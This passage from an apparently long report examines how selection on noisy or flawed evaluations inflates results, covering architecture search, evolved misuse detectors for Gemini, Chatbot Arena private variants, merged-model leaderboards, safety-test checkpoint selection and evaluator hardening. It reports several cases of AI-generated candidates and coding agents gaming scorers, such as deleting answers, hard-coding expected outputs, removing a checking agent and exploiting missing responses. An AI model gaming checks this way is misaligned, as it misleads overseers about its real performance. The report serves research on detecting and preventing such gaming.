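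A correlation of 0.715 is enough to make a search useful. If scores and accuracies both followed bell curves, the top-scoring network out of 1,000 would on average be about 2.4 standard deviations more accurate than a typical one, compared with 3.2 for the most accurate network. But the correlation describes the whole range of candidates, while a search uses only the top. If the highest scores mostly go to networks that are merely large, the selected network could be much worse than this calculation suggests.

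### Searched networks and random ones

An obvious way to check an architecture search is to compare the network it selects with randomly chosen ones. Around 2019, researchers found that many published searches had skipped this comparison or done it badly.

To test random search fairly, Li and Talwalkar stopped training unpromising networks early, a common way to save time in hyperparameter search. Earlier comparisons had given random search only a few trials or trained every network fully. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, random search found a network with a test error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method that used reinforcement learning to propose designs. The two were also nearly equal on a language task. DARTS, a gradient-based method, still did better than this version of random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

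"Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search" (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) checked 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods and found that none could be reproduced exactly, because each lacked random seeds, code or other details. Ten of the 12 reported only the best network found, apparently from a single run, so readers could not tell how much of the result was luck.

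*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) went further and removed the search altogether. Networks drawn at random from the usual sets of designs were very competitive with those found by search. Experts had built these sets so carefully that the average design was good, and the training procedure affected accuracy more than the choice of design did.

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling from random search. Random sampling takes one network without looking at its score, so its accuracy reflects the set of designs and the training procedure. Random search scores many networks and keeps the best. A new method has to beat random search before its results can be credited to how it chooses candidates.

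*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) concluded that architecture search "by and large does not work" and that poor statistics had hidden this. Its main example was a study of randomly wired networks meant to give the field a baseline. More than three-quarters of the citing papers that *Pitfalls* examined instead treated the random networks as a success for architecture search.

Later work supports a milder conclusion. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search*, which covers about 1,000 papers, notes that the best of $k$ random networks should land in roughly the top $100/k$ percent. With 100 trials, that is the top 1%, which is hard to improve on when most designs are good. Some studies have found that random search does badly in larger, less carefully built sets of designs.

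*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that random search still often matches or beats structured methods on the same budget. But careful searches can do better. Yang and colleagues used their method to choose a network from the DARTS search space, trained it from scratch on five seeds, and got an average CIFAR-10 error of 2.81%. This beat random selection from the same candidates under the same training procedure. It is only slightly below the 2.85% that random search achieved in 2019, although the two experiments trained their networks differently.

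These comparisons show that a high score at the end of a search is weak evidence that the search caused it, although none of them counted cases of gaming. A team that selects for safety could likewise wrongly credit its search for a refusal rate that almost any candidate would have reached.

### Evolved misuse detectors

Google DeepMind has applied architecture search to a safety tool. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed small classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The classifiers read internal activations that Gemini, Google's language model, already produces when processing a request, so they are more than 10,000 times cheaper than having a second language model check the request. Their main weakness was long prompts, where a harmful request can be a tiny part of the text.

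The team started AlphaEvolve from a simple detector and had it generate and score about 2,500 designs. Each design's fitness was the largest of several weighted error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary requests. The search closed about half the gap in test error between the starting detector and the best possible performance.

A detector's accuracy depends on its random starting weights, and Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the large early improvement came from designs that happened to get good seeds. The evolved detectors also improved on the starting one by less in the final comparison than in the search's own scores. To reduce the noise, the researchers had the evaluator train each design with several seeds.

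That final comparison used a revised error measure and new training data. For each design, the team trained 100 copies and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

| Error on test data | In the search's score | Starting detector | Early evolved design | Final evolved design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | Yes | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | Yes | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
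| Known jailbreaks missed | No | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | No | 43.4% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| Overall weighted error | – | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |

The search fixed the problem with long prompts, which its score covered. The score left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, and the evolved designs missed far more of them than the starting detector did. The evolved designs did better on attacks rewritten as stories, which the score also left out, so an unmeasured property doesn't always get worse. These rates depend on where the team sets the alarm threshold. In an earlier version of the comparison, which gave less weight to missed attacks, the final evolved design missed 47% of known jailbreaks and the starting detector missed 1.7%. In that version, the evolved design did worse on story-style attacks,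 missing 60% of them compared with 48% for the starting detector.

The final evolved design still performed about as well as the best hand-designed detectors, with no statistically significant difference. The comparison may slightly favour evolution, because its score included some long prompts that the team otherwise reserved for testing. The evolved designs also did well when the team retrained them on a different language model and unrelated classification tasks, but no better than the kind of detector the search had started from.

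In a related search, the team used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompts that generate test attacks. The evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack, and early runs exploited this. The team mitigated the problem by counting missing responses as failures. GenProg's comparison code had similarly given full marks for a missing file. Kramár and colleagues write that such surprising failures were common in their searches, though they give no count.

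## Observed practice in choosing among model variants

A company that uses gradients to train 20 versions of a model, tests them all and releases the top scorer has run one round of gradient-free search, because it chose among the versions using only their scores. Companies rarely describe this step in detail, so most of the evidence comes from two public leaderboards and a few frank accounts by developers.

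### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. On the site's scale, a model rated $D$ points above its opponent should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}},$$

so a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes.

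Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled battles on the site from January to March 2025 and traced unnamed models to their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Developers could see the private scores and publish only the best. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, one developer tested 27 private variants and then made public one that ranked second.

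Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by running a simulation and by submitting models to the real site. In the simulation, where variants had an average rating of 1,200, the best of 20 scored about 50 points higher, though a summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants. On the site, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

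LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, puts the boost at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains much of the disagreement. The 50-point simulation combines lucky errors with real differences between variants, while LMArena simulated identical variants, whose scores differ only by luck. LMArena thinks a benchmark should identify the better variant.

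A rough calculation supports the operators' number. With 3,000 votes against an equal opponent, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than luck would produce with that many votes. The share of a real developer's gain that comes from luck therefore depends on how much its variants differ, which outsiders don't know.

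LMArena also correctly points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, which means the 17-point gap was probably noise. But Singh and colleagues object that developers can keep the higher of two noisy scores, and overlapping margins don't answer that objection.

The operators' better argument is that the bias fades as new votes arrive, but it may fade slowly. If the site pools old and new votes, a model that starts 11 points too high after 3,000 votes will still be about 7 points too high after 2,000 new votes. Reducing the error to one point would take about 30,000 new votes. Discarding the votes used for selection would remove this error at once.

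Collecting new votes can't fix a mismatch between the model tested and the model released. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators, who said Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned to appeal to human voters. They said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the openly released version as a separate entry.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by researchers at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena. LMArena says any developer may test variants and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as it did for xAI or OpenAI.

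Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time per developer. The operators adopted milder rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, a score was "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Under the version dated April 30, 2026, titled *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. If a model debuts on Arena before its general release, the developer must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.

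Private testing also gives developers data to train on. Singh and colleagues report that going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

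### Merged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran a leaderboard that scored submissions on public benchmarks. Anyone could merge two high-scoring models, submit the result, and then merge it with another. The users together ran an unplanned evolutionary search, with the leaderboard's average score as the fitness.

xxyyy123, in *Suggestions for improving the leaderboard*, complained that merged models and models tuned on preference data had taken all the top ranks. In the same thread, another user compared Mistral-7B, a popular base model, with the best score that any of its descendants had reached on each benchmark.

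| Benchmark | Gain over Mistral-7B, in points |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30.6 |
| ARC (science questions) | 13.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 5.1 |
| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 4.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.1 |

Luck can explain only a little of this. If 7,500 equally good models answered GSM8K's 1,319 questions with independent errors, the luckiest would score about 5 points above its true accuracy. Some of the rest is real improvement, because training on mathematics makes models better at it. But the operators found that some models descended from parents whose training data contained material from GSM8K or TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks with the largest gains.

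Merging spread this contamination. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every seven-billion-weight model that scored above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Most were merges that included Turdus, whose creator had acknowledged the problem. The operators flagged the models on the list. The descendants of a high scorer inherited its false advantage, as with the scheduling exploit that Oved and colleagues found. The people merging models may not have known about the contamination, since some were using merges of merges whose original parents had been deleted.

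The Open LLM Leaderboard's operators first responded by hiding merged models in the default view. gate369, in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, objected that this stigmatized merging. Another user replied that an ordinary Mistral model scoring 66.7 performed about as well as merges scoring around 76. This was a hobbyist's impression, but the operators also said that test results for repeatedly merged models often didn't carry over to actual use.

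Some users then removed the "merge" tag from their models' descriptions so that the models would reappear. In *Flagging merged models with incorrect metadata*, a maintainer, clefourrier, announced that the site would flag such models automatically. In June 2024, the operators replaced all the benchmarks with six new ones, chosen partly because models were unlikely to have trained on them (Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, 2024, *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let’s make it steep again*). They also introduced a list of recommended models and let users vote on which submissions to test first.

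Besides contamination, Fourrier and colleagues suspected that choosing parents for their scores on certain benchmarks might raise the merged model's scores on those benchmarks without improving its real-world quality, though they said this needed more research. On the new tests, some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. These shifts don't measure how much gaming had occurred, because the new tests were also harder and covered different skills.

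The dispute over tags continued after the new benchmarks were introduced. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit complained that merges were still listed as ordinary models, and the operators offered to flag any that users reported. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

### Merging by hand at Cohere

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a model with 111 billion weights, describes a manual search over model merges. Cohere trained six expert models from one shared starting model, one each for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual tasks, long documents and answering from retrieved documents. It merged them by averaging their weights, trained a second set of six from the result, and merged those too.

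Cohere's engineers searched for the share each expert should have in the average. They raised an expert's share if the current merge was weak in its field, and they tried small changes to every share in the best merge so far. This is close to what an evolution strategy does with merge coefficients, except that people decided which merge was best. The engineers also built merges that left out one expert, to see whether it was harming the others.

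The shares must add up to one, so giving the mathematics expert more weight means giving another expert less. Cohere found that raising an expert's share usually helped in that expert's field, but the damage in other fields was much harder to predict. The company used 500 evaluation metrics to inform the final model, and its safety tests included the public benchmark XSTest and internal data sets. In its account of merging, Cohere doesn't say how many merges it tried or how it weighed safety against the other metrics.

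Cohere calls evaluation a major bottleneck, because making a merge takes little computation but testing one takes a lot. It also trained the model further after the second merge, and reports that this last stage contributed most to the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully. A safety score from the merging stage would therefore be weak evidence of how safe the released model is.

### Safety tests and the choice of checkpoint

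Developers also test snapshots of a model during training, called checkpoints. If they keep adjusting the training until a checkpoint passes the safety tests, they are selecting on those tests. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist made this criticism of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the company's report on how it tested the model. Anthropic had run the same tests on many checkpoints and used the results to guide training. In a footnote, nostalgebraist added that the released model might just be the first "lucky roll" to pass.

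Suppose every checkpoint misbehaves in 5% of situations, and a checkpoint passes a test if it behaves well in 50 randomly chosen situations. Each checkpoint has about an 8% chance of passing. If a company tests 20 checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%, although none is safer than the others. The 80% figure assumes that checkpoints fail independently. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same prompts, so the chance that at least one passes a fixed test could be much lower.

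Two people who had worked on the card replied. One said the team's stopping rule was closer to continuing until it was reasonably confident that there were "no remaining issues severe enough to be worth delaying the launch over". The team gave more attention to tests that had not already influenced training, but it did not have a "completely strict train-test separation" because it had not deliberately set any test aside until the end.

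The other co-author said that the team had not iterated very hard against its alignment assessment, and that its testers adapted their methods instead of relying on a fixed set of questions. The co-author conceded that adapting the tests only delays the problem, since a team can also keep training until its best testers find nothing. The case for release rested on the model's limited capabilities, and the assessment was not meant to prove the model safe.

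Testing many snapshots also has an advantage. The first co-author argued that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point during development, and the team had looked at early snapshots as well as the final one. This is a good argument only if people consider all the results, rather than just those from the snapshot that passed.

Outside audits may examine a checkpoint that the company doesn't release. The forum post *notes on claude 4 system card* points out that Apollo Research, an outside safety group, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, and that the card had no Apollo results for the final version. Anthropic may have fixed the problems Apollo found, but readers had no outside test of whether the fixes worked.

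A poor safety result doesn't always lead a company to reject a checkpoint. In its system card for the later model Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that it dealt with some safety problems largely by changing the instructions its app gives the model, and that it was working on training fixes for future releases. Anthropic assessed the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it internally. Such a test can stop a bad model from being used, but a company that keeps revising the model until it passes is also selecting on that test.

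### Scores without their rejected rivals

Developers rarely publish the variants they reject, so an outsider usually can't calculate how much selection inflated the chosen variant's score. Suppose a company reports that its model refused 97% of 200 harmful requests. If it tested only that model, 97% is a fair estimate. If it tested 50 equally good variants, each on its own random sample of requests, and reported the best score, the true rate could be about 93%.

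Even the number of variants would not be enough without knowing how noisy the test was and how much the variants differed. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. This suggests private testing was common, but it doesn't show how many candidates competed for any one release. In a March 2024 policy, LMSYS, which then ran the site, said it would share some votes on models that never reached the leaderboard, but would label those models "anonymous". Without the developers' names, outsiders can't match the rejected variants to the winner.

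Chatbot Arena is also unusually visible, because members of the public do the testing and researchers can collect their head-to-head comparisons of models. A company's internal safety tests produce no such public record. If the company published the scores of its rejected variants, readers could estimate how much of the winning variant's lead was luck.

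## Evaluator designs that close loopholes and limit overfitting

Publishing the scores of rejected variants helps readers correct an inflated result after a search has ended. A team can also design its evaluator to give the search less to exploit. The design that helps depends on the evaluator's flaw. Researchers have tested a few of these designs against alternatives. The rest are advice from people who saw their own searches exploit an evaluator.

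### Randomizing what a solution must not rely on

Sims patched his simulator after his creatures had exploited its faults. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposes a way to make such faults useless before a search finds them. A robot simulation models some real-world facts that the robot needs for its task, but it also contains filler, which the program needs to run but which corresponds to nothing real. Jakobi recommends changing the filler at random between trials and averaging each controller's score over several trials. A controller that relies on the filler will do well in some trials and badly in others, so it will lose to one that ignores the filler. He says the modelled facts should also vary slightly between trials, so that the search favours controllers that tolerate errors in the model.

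The variation has to come between trials, because a search can select controllers that rely on noise present in every trial. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers in a simulation with more noise than the real robot had. Some controllers came to depend on the extra noise, so they scored reliably well in simulation but failed badly on the robot.

Jakobi's first test of the rule used a small wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot passed a light on one side of a corridor and had to turn toward that side at the junction. Instead of simulating the junction, the program moved the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of a second one, facing its wall. This left a wall behind the robot where a real junction has an opening, so the program set the sensor readings from that stretch sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes at random. The real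 robot turned the correct way in all 60 trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

In the second test, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square while lamps flashed at different frequencies. The simulation fixed only the brightness ranges of the walls and the shapes, and floor and ceiling pixels could take any value. The robot succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. Controllers that an earlier team had evolved on the real robot were about 80% reliable at best and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

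These results are strong, but Jakobi doesn't report running the same simulations without the variation, so the results don't measure how much the variation contributed. The variation also made the search harder. The type of network the earlier team had used repeatedly failed to evolve, and Jakobi had to replace it. With too much variation, no controller succeeds.

Someone also has to recognize which details in the simulation are filler. For example, if a sensor returns values between 0 and 13, a programmer might simulate it as always returning 7, and a controller could come to depend on that value. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, object that Jakobi gives no general method for choosing what to vary and how, a choice that is especially hard for walking robots. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, write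 that researchers still lack methods for choosing suitable ranges of variation.

The wording of a prompt is often incidental to the task a language model is being tested on. The layer merge that Akiba and colleagues evolved did worse under a test suite with a different prompt style. If the search had scored each candidate with several prompt styles, a merge that worked with only one would have been less likely to be selected, though nobody appears to have tested this.

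For evolved circuits, the equivalent is to score each candidate on several chips and under several conditions, so that a circuit that relies on a quirk scores lower wherever that quirk is missing. Thompson pursued this idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

The rule for combining scores across chips also affects which circuits are selected. A circuit that scores 100% on four chips and zero on a fifth averages 80%, which beats a circuit that scores 78% on all five. Selecting on the lowest score would favor the second circuit. But early in a search, almost every circuit may score zero on at least one chip, and selecting on the lowest score then can't separate the better circuits from the worse ones.

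### Scoring agreement with the real robot

Randomizing the simulator protects only against errors in the parts that someone thought to randomize. Mouret and colleagues instead test a few candidates on the real robot and use the results to learn where the simulator is wrong.

They first measured the problem on a four-legged robot whose walk depended on two adjustable numbers. Over ten runs, the best controllers from the simulator covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds in simulation, but only 411 on the real robot. The team then tried 5,500 settings in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot. The simulator had four regions of fast walks, while the robot seemed to have only one. Some settings worked well in both, so the simulator was accurate for part of the search space. It was least accurate for unstable walks and for those that depended on how the feet slipped.

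The transferability approach scores each candidate on the distance it walks in simulation and on a prediction of how closely its simulated path matches the path it would take in reality. The program makes this prediction from three features of the simulated walk (distance, average height and final heading), using the candidates it has already tested on the robot. Every 20 generations, it tests the candidate that differs most from the others on the robot and updates the prediction. At the end, it picks the fastest candidate whose predicted match is above a set level.

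With about ten tests on the robot, this method found walks that went farther on the real robot than those from every alternative the team tried, and the differences were statistically significant. The alternatives included evolving directly on the robot, adjusting the walk that scored best in simulation on the robot, and learning to predict real distance from a few tests. These results make the method one of the better-tested remedies for simulator defects, although the main experiment searched over only two parameters.

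The method also gives up some performance because it avoids whatever the simulator can't predict, including some good solutions. It did not find the best walks, which covered about 1,500 millimetres both in simulation and in reality.

Learning where a simulator fails can be easier than learning what really happens. Predicting real walking distance requires capturing the physics of walking, while predicting the simulator's errors may require only a simple rule, such as flagging any walk with very fast leg movements. The same approach might work with an inexpensive automated safety judge and a small number of careful human ratings. A program could learn which kinds of answer the judge and the human raters score differently, and the search could avoid them. But the search could also exploit mistakes in the program's predictions, so people would have to keep rating new candidates as the search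 continued.

### Tests that evolve with the candidates

A missing test is hard to fix by randomizing, because randomizing only varies tests that already exist. One response is to search for new tests and candidates at the same time, as Danny Hillis did in 1990 with sorting networks.

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the values at two positions if they are in the wrong order. The best network then known for 16 values used 60 comparisons. A network that sorts all 65,536 lists of zeros and ones will sort any input, but that was too many lists to run on every candidate. Random samples stopped being useful once most candidates could sort nearly all of them. Hillis therefore evolved small groups of test lists, which gained fitness when the networks failed on them. His best network had 65 comparisons without the evolving tests and 61 with them.

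Such tests can find only the failures that their format allows. For example, if every evolved test is a harmful request, the tests will never reveal that a model refuses harmless requests.

The two populations can also cycle. Suppose a merged model can keep its refusals in any two of English, French and German, but not in all three. If the current models are weak in German, the tests shift to German, and models with good German refusals but weak French ones take over. The tests then shift to French, and later to English, until the models are weak in German again. Each generation improves on the tests it faces, but the models don't improve overall. Keeping an archive of old tests would reveal the cycle, but every candidate would have to take more tests.

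An arms race can also stall if the tests become so hard that every candidate fails them all, because selection can't favor any candidate when all have the same score. A designer can reduce this risk by rewarding tests that separate good candidates from bad ones rather than tests that every candidate fails. Because the tests keep changing, scores from different generations can't be compared, so the team needs a fixed test outside the search to measure progress.

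When the tests are also optimized, they can game their evaluator. Hillis's tests were lists of numbers to sort, and every list has a correct order, so a test couldn't score well by being unsolvable. In a search for prompts that defeat a safety filter, a prompt can score well without defeating the filter. Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem when missing responses counted as successful attacks.

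### Fresh data and second tests

The remedies for noise are simpler. One is to draw new questions and random seeds in each generation, so that a candidate's descendants can't keep benefiting from a few lucky questions. The evaluator then has to rescore the survivors from earlier generations. Otherwise, a merge with a true accuracy of 50% that once scored 60% would keep its place until another candidate scored above 60%. Jakobi's program for the maze robot rescored both parents every time it produced a new controller.

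Another remedy is to test the finalists again. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good merges with 250 questions each, the winner scored about 60% instead of its true 50%. The team could instead give each merge 200 questions and then give the top 20 another 2,500 each. The number of answers to mark would be the same, but the best finalist would score only about 52% in the second round. A final test of that merge alone, on questions not used to choose it, would have no upward bias. This requires a larger supply of questions, which may be hard to get for rare kinds of harm.

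In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) draw on ten case studies in which language models evolved code for computer systems. They recommend using the median of several evaluations when a score is noisy. They don't measure the benefit, but they describe how noise caused harm in a network simulation with random start times. One search method first compared each new program with its parent on a small sample, and it rejected 89 to 97% of proposals.

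Cheng and colleagues measured how the amount of detail in each evaluation's feedback affects the search. The task was to schedule computing jobs on cheap machines that a cloud company may take back. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when the language model received only the total cost, by 13.0% when it received details of the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2% when it received a full breakdown of every scenario. They attribute the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting. This fits the theory that a search overfits more when it gets more information about the test, although the result comes from only one task.

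Their evidence for using varied test cases is less clear. They report in the main text that testing on a single pattern of machine availability made the evolved program worse on new patterns. But in an appendix, the results of a search that used 3% of the training data look similar to those of one that used all of it.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's Ladder limits what a search can learn from a test that it consults many times. The organizer chooses a step size and releases a new score only if a candidate beats the last released score by more than one step. The released score is also rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, the search sees the old score again. With steps of 2 points, a run might go like this:

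| Candidate | Actual score | Needed for a new release | Released score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | – | 70 |
| 2 | 71.4 | above 72 | 70 |
| 3 | 68.2 | above 72 | 70 |
| 4 | 72.6 | above 72 | 72 |
| 5 | 73.8 | above 74 | 72 |
| 6 | 75.2 | above 74 | 76 |
| 7 | 77.0 | above 78 | 76 |

The search gets no signal that the second candidate was better than the third. This defeats the leaderboard attack described earlier, which built a high score from 1,000 random lists of answers to 250 questions. With steps of 3 points, the attacker would learn about only a few record-setting lists, since random lists rarely score above 60%. If three of them scored 54%, 57% and 60%, their majority vote would score about 60%, compared with 87% when the attacker sees every score.

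The Ladder also has a worst-case guarantee, which comes from counting the possible histories of released scores. Suppose a search submits 1,000 candidates to a test with 10,000 questions, and the released score rises in steps of 5 points. The score can climb through at most 20 levels, and each level is first reached at one of the 1,000 submissions or never, so there are at most $1{,}001^{20}$ possible histories. With 95% confidence, the final winner's exact test score is within about 8 points of its true accuracy. If the search received every exact score, the same calculation would give a margin of 68 points. The guarantee requires a large test, because with 250 questions even the Ladder's margin would be 53 points.

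The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, scores each candidate on both the data the search uses freely and the holdout. If the two scores are close, the method returns only the score the search already had. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise added. For example, with a threshold of 4 points, it returns 78% for a candidate that scores 78% on the search data and 76% on the holdout. For one that scores 85% and 76%, it returns a number near 76%. Each noisy score uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget is gone, the team needs a new holdout.

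Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on their simulation with random labels, where the true accuracy was 50%. The measured accuracy stayed near 50%, whereas an ordinary holdout had given over 63%.

Neither tool can guide an evolution strategy directly. The strategy depends on differences in score among its 30 noisy copies, and the Ladder would give nearly all of them the same score. A team could score each round on a separate set of questions and use the protected test only to choose among checkpoints or decide when to stop. Both tools also miss defects in the evaluator, because a candidate that exploits a bug in the scoring code will exceed any improvement threshold and score similarly on both sets of questions.

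### Closing loopholes in code

When a candidate is a program, the scoring code should run where the candidate can't read or change it. The candidate should return only plain data, such as a list of ordinary numbers, and the evaluator should calculate everything else. This would have stopped GenProg's candidate from deleting the correct answers and AlphaEvolve's from redefining the length of a list. The argument for isolation is convincing, but it rests on incidents like these, not on a comparison of the number of hacks with and without it.

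*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a search system that uses a different kind of isolation. Each coding agent works in its own copy of the files, so several agents can run at once without overwriting each other's work. But every copy includes the evaluation code, so this isolation doesn't hide the scorer from the candidates.

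Another defence is to check an invariant, a condition that every valid answer must satisfy. Cheng and colleagues evolved a program to spread the parts of a language model called experts evenly over several processors. One candidate achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert. In another task, a program cut the cost of sending data between clouds by 90% because it didn't send all the data. A check on what arrived would have caught this.

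An evaluator should treat a crash, a timeout or a missing answer as a failure. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs a low score instead of zero, since a broken program may contain a good idea. In one run, a candidate that hit a 600-second time limit became the best program after a repair. A low score still counts as a failure if it is always below the score of the worst valid program. Otherwise, a weak candidate could improve its score by crashing.

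A team can also limit what the search may edit. Cheng and colleagues write that hacks became more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite the whole file instead of making small changes in marked regions. For example, one program deleted the variable that held a processor's memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. Cheng and colleagues give examples but no rates. The software also has to enforce the limits on editing. Poudel and colleagues found that their search ignored comments marking the editable part.

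Limiting edits can rule out the best solution if it needs a change outside the marked region. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety. Another of their experiments shows the risk of allowing broader changes. They evolved a team of language-model agents that write software together, using a score that penalized failures in checking the work. When the search could change which agents were on the team, it removed the agent that checked the work. The team's success rate fell to 30%, compared with 53% for a version evolved under tighter limits.

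### Agents that look for hacks

Ishibashi and colleagues also gave Vesper a second agent, which reads each candidate's code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The search can't use a flagged candidate as a parent, so an obvious hack can't spread through the population. They tested this on one task, packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of the radii. Each setting had two runs and the same token budget, which included the detector's tokens. In half of the settings, the agents could look up earlier attempts in a database.

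| Language model | Database | Flagged as hacks | Best valid score with detector | Best valid score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the detector improved results for the stronger model, but that model's best valid scores were the same or lower with the detector on. For the weaker model, the detector used tokens without flagging any hacks. The percentages of flagged hacks are hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how often the detector was wrong.

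Without the detector, the stronger model's top scores exceeded ten billion. The researchers afterward discarded any score above 3. They could have set such a limit from the start, because the circles' total area can't exceed 1, so the sum of 26 radii can't exceed $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, or about 2.88. That check takes almost no computation, but only a full test for overlaps would catch a false score of 2.7. Oved and colleagues found no exploits in 120 circle-packing runs with an evaluator that checked every output. They used a different language model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests fixing the evaluator before adding a detector.

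*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how well hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and language-model judges detect specification gaming. Coding agents worked on 154 hard programming problems with test files they could read and edit, and people reviewed the solutions that any method flagged. The study did not involve evolutionary search.

The judges did best, and two of the seven language models tested made no mistakes on problems with sound tests. The evidence is thin, however, because the published rates imply only four clear hacks on those problems. A judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time. People also didn't review most of the solutions that no method had flagged, so some hacks may have gone undetected.

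Hidden tests added little. Three of Claude Code's solutions took shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem but passed both the visible and hidden tests, because neither set covered the cases where the shortcuts failed. The check for edited files produced false positives. Gemini sometimes deleted the testing script, but its solutions were correct in all of those cases, and Gabor and colleagues think it was just tidying up.

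Nine of the problems had faulty or ambiguous tests, which could reject a correct answer. Agents hard-coded the expected answers on 22 to 44% of these problems, compared with 0 to 2% of the others. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the gap is large. Fixing such tests may therefore prevent more hacks than a detector would catch.

A detector that decides which candidates can become parents is part of the fitness function. The search then selects candidates that score well without being flagged, including high-scoring hacks that the detector misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are hacks and the detector removes 90 of them. If hacks all score higher than honest solutions, the remaining ten will still rank above the 900 honest candidates.

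If the detector missed these candidates by chance, it will catch most of their offspring in the next generation. But if it missed them because of something in the code that the offspring inherit, such as a harmless-looking comment, it will keep missing them and the hack will spread. Ofria's test for fast-replicating organisms failed this way, because the organisms that survived were those that behaved differently during the test.

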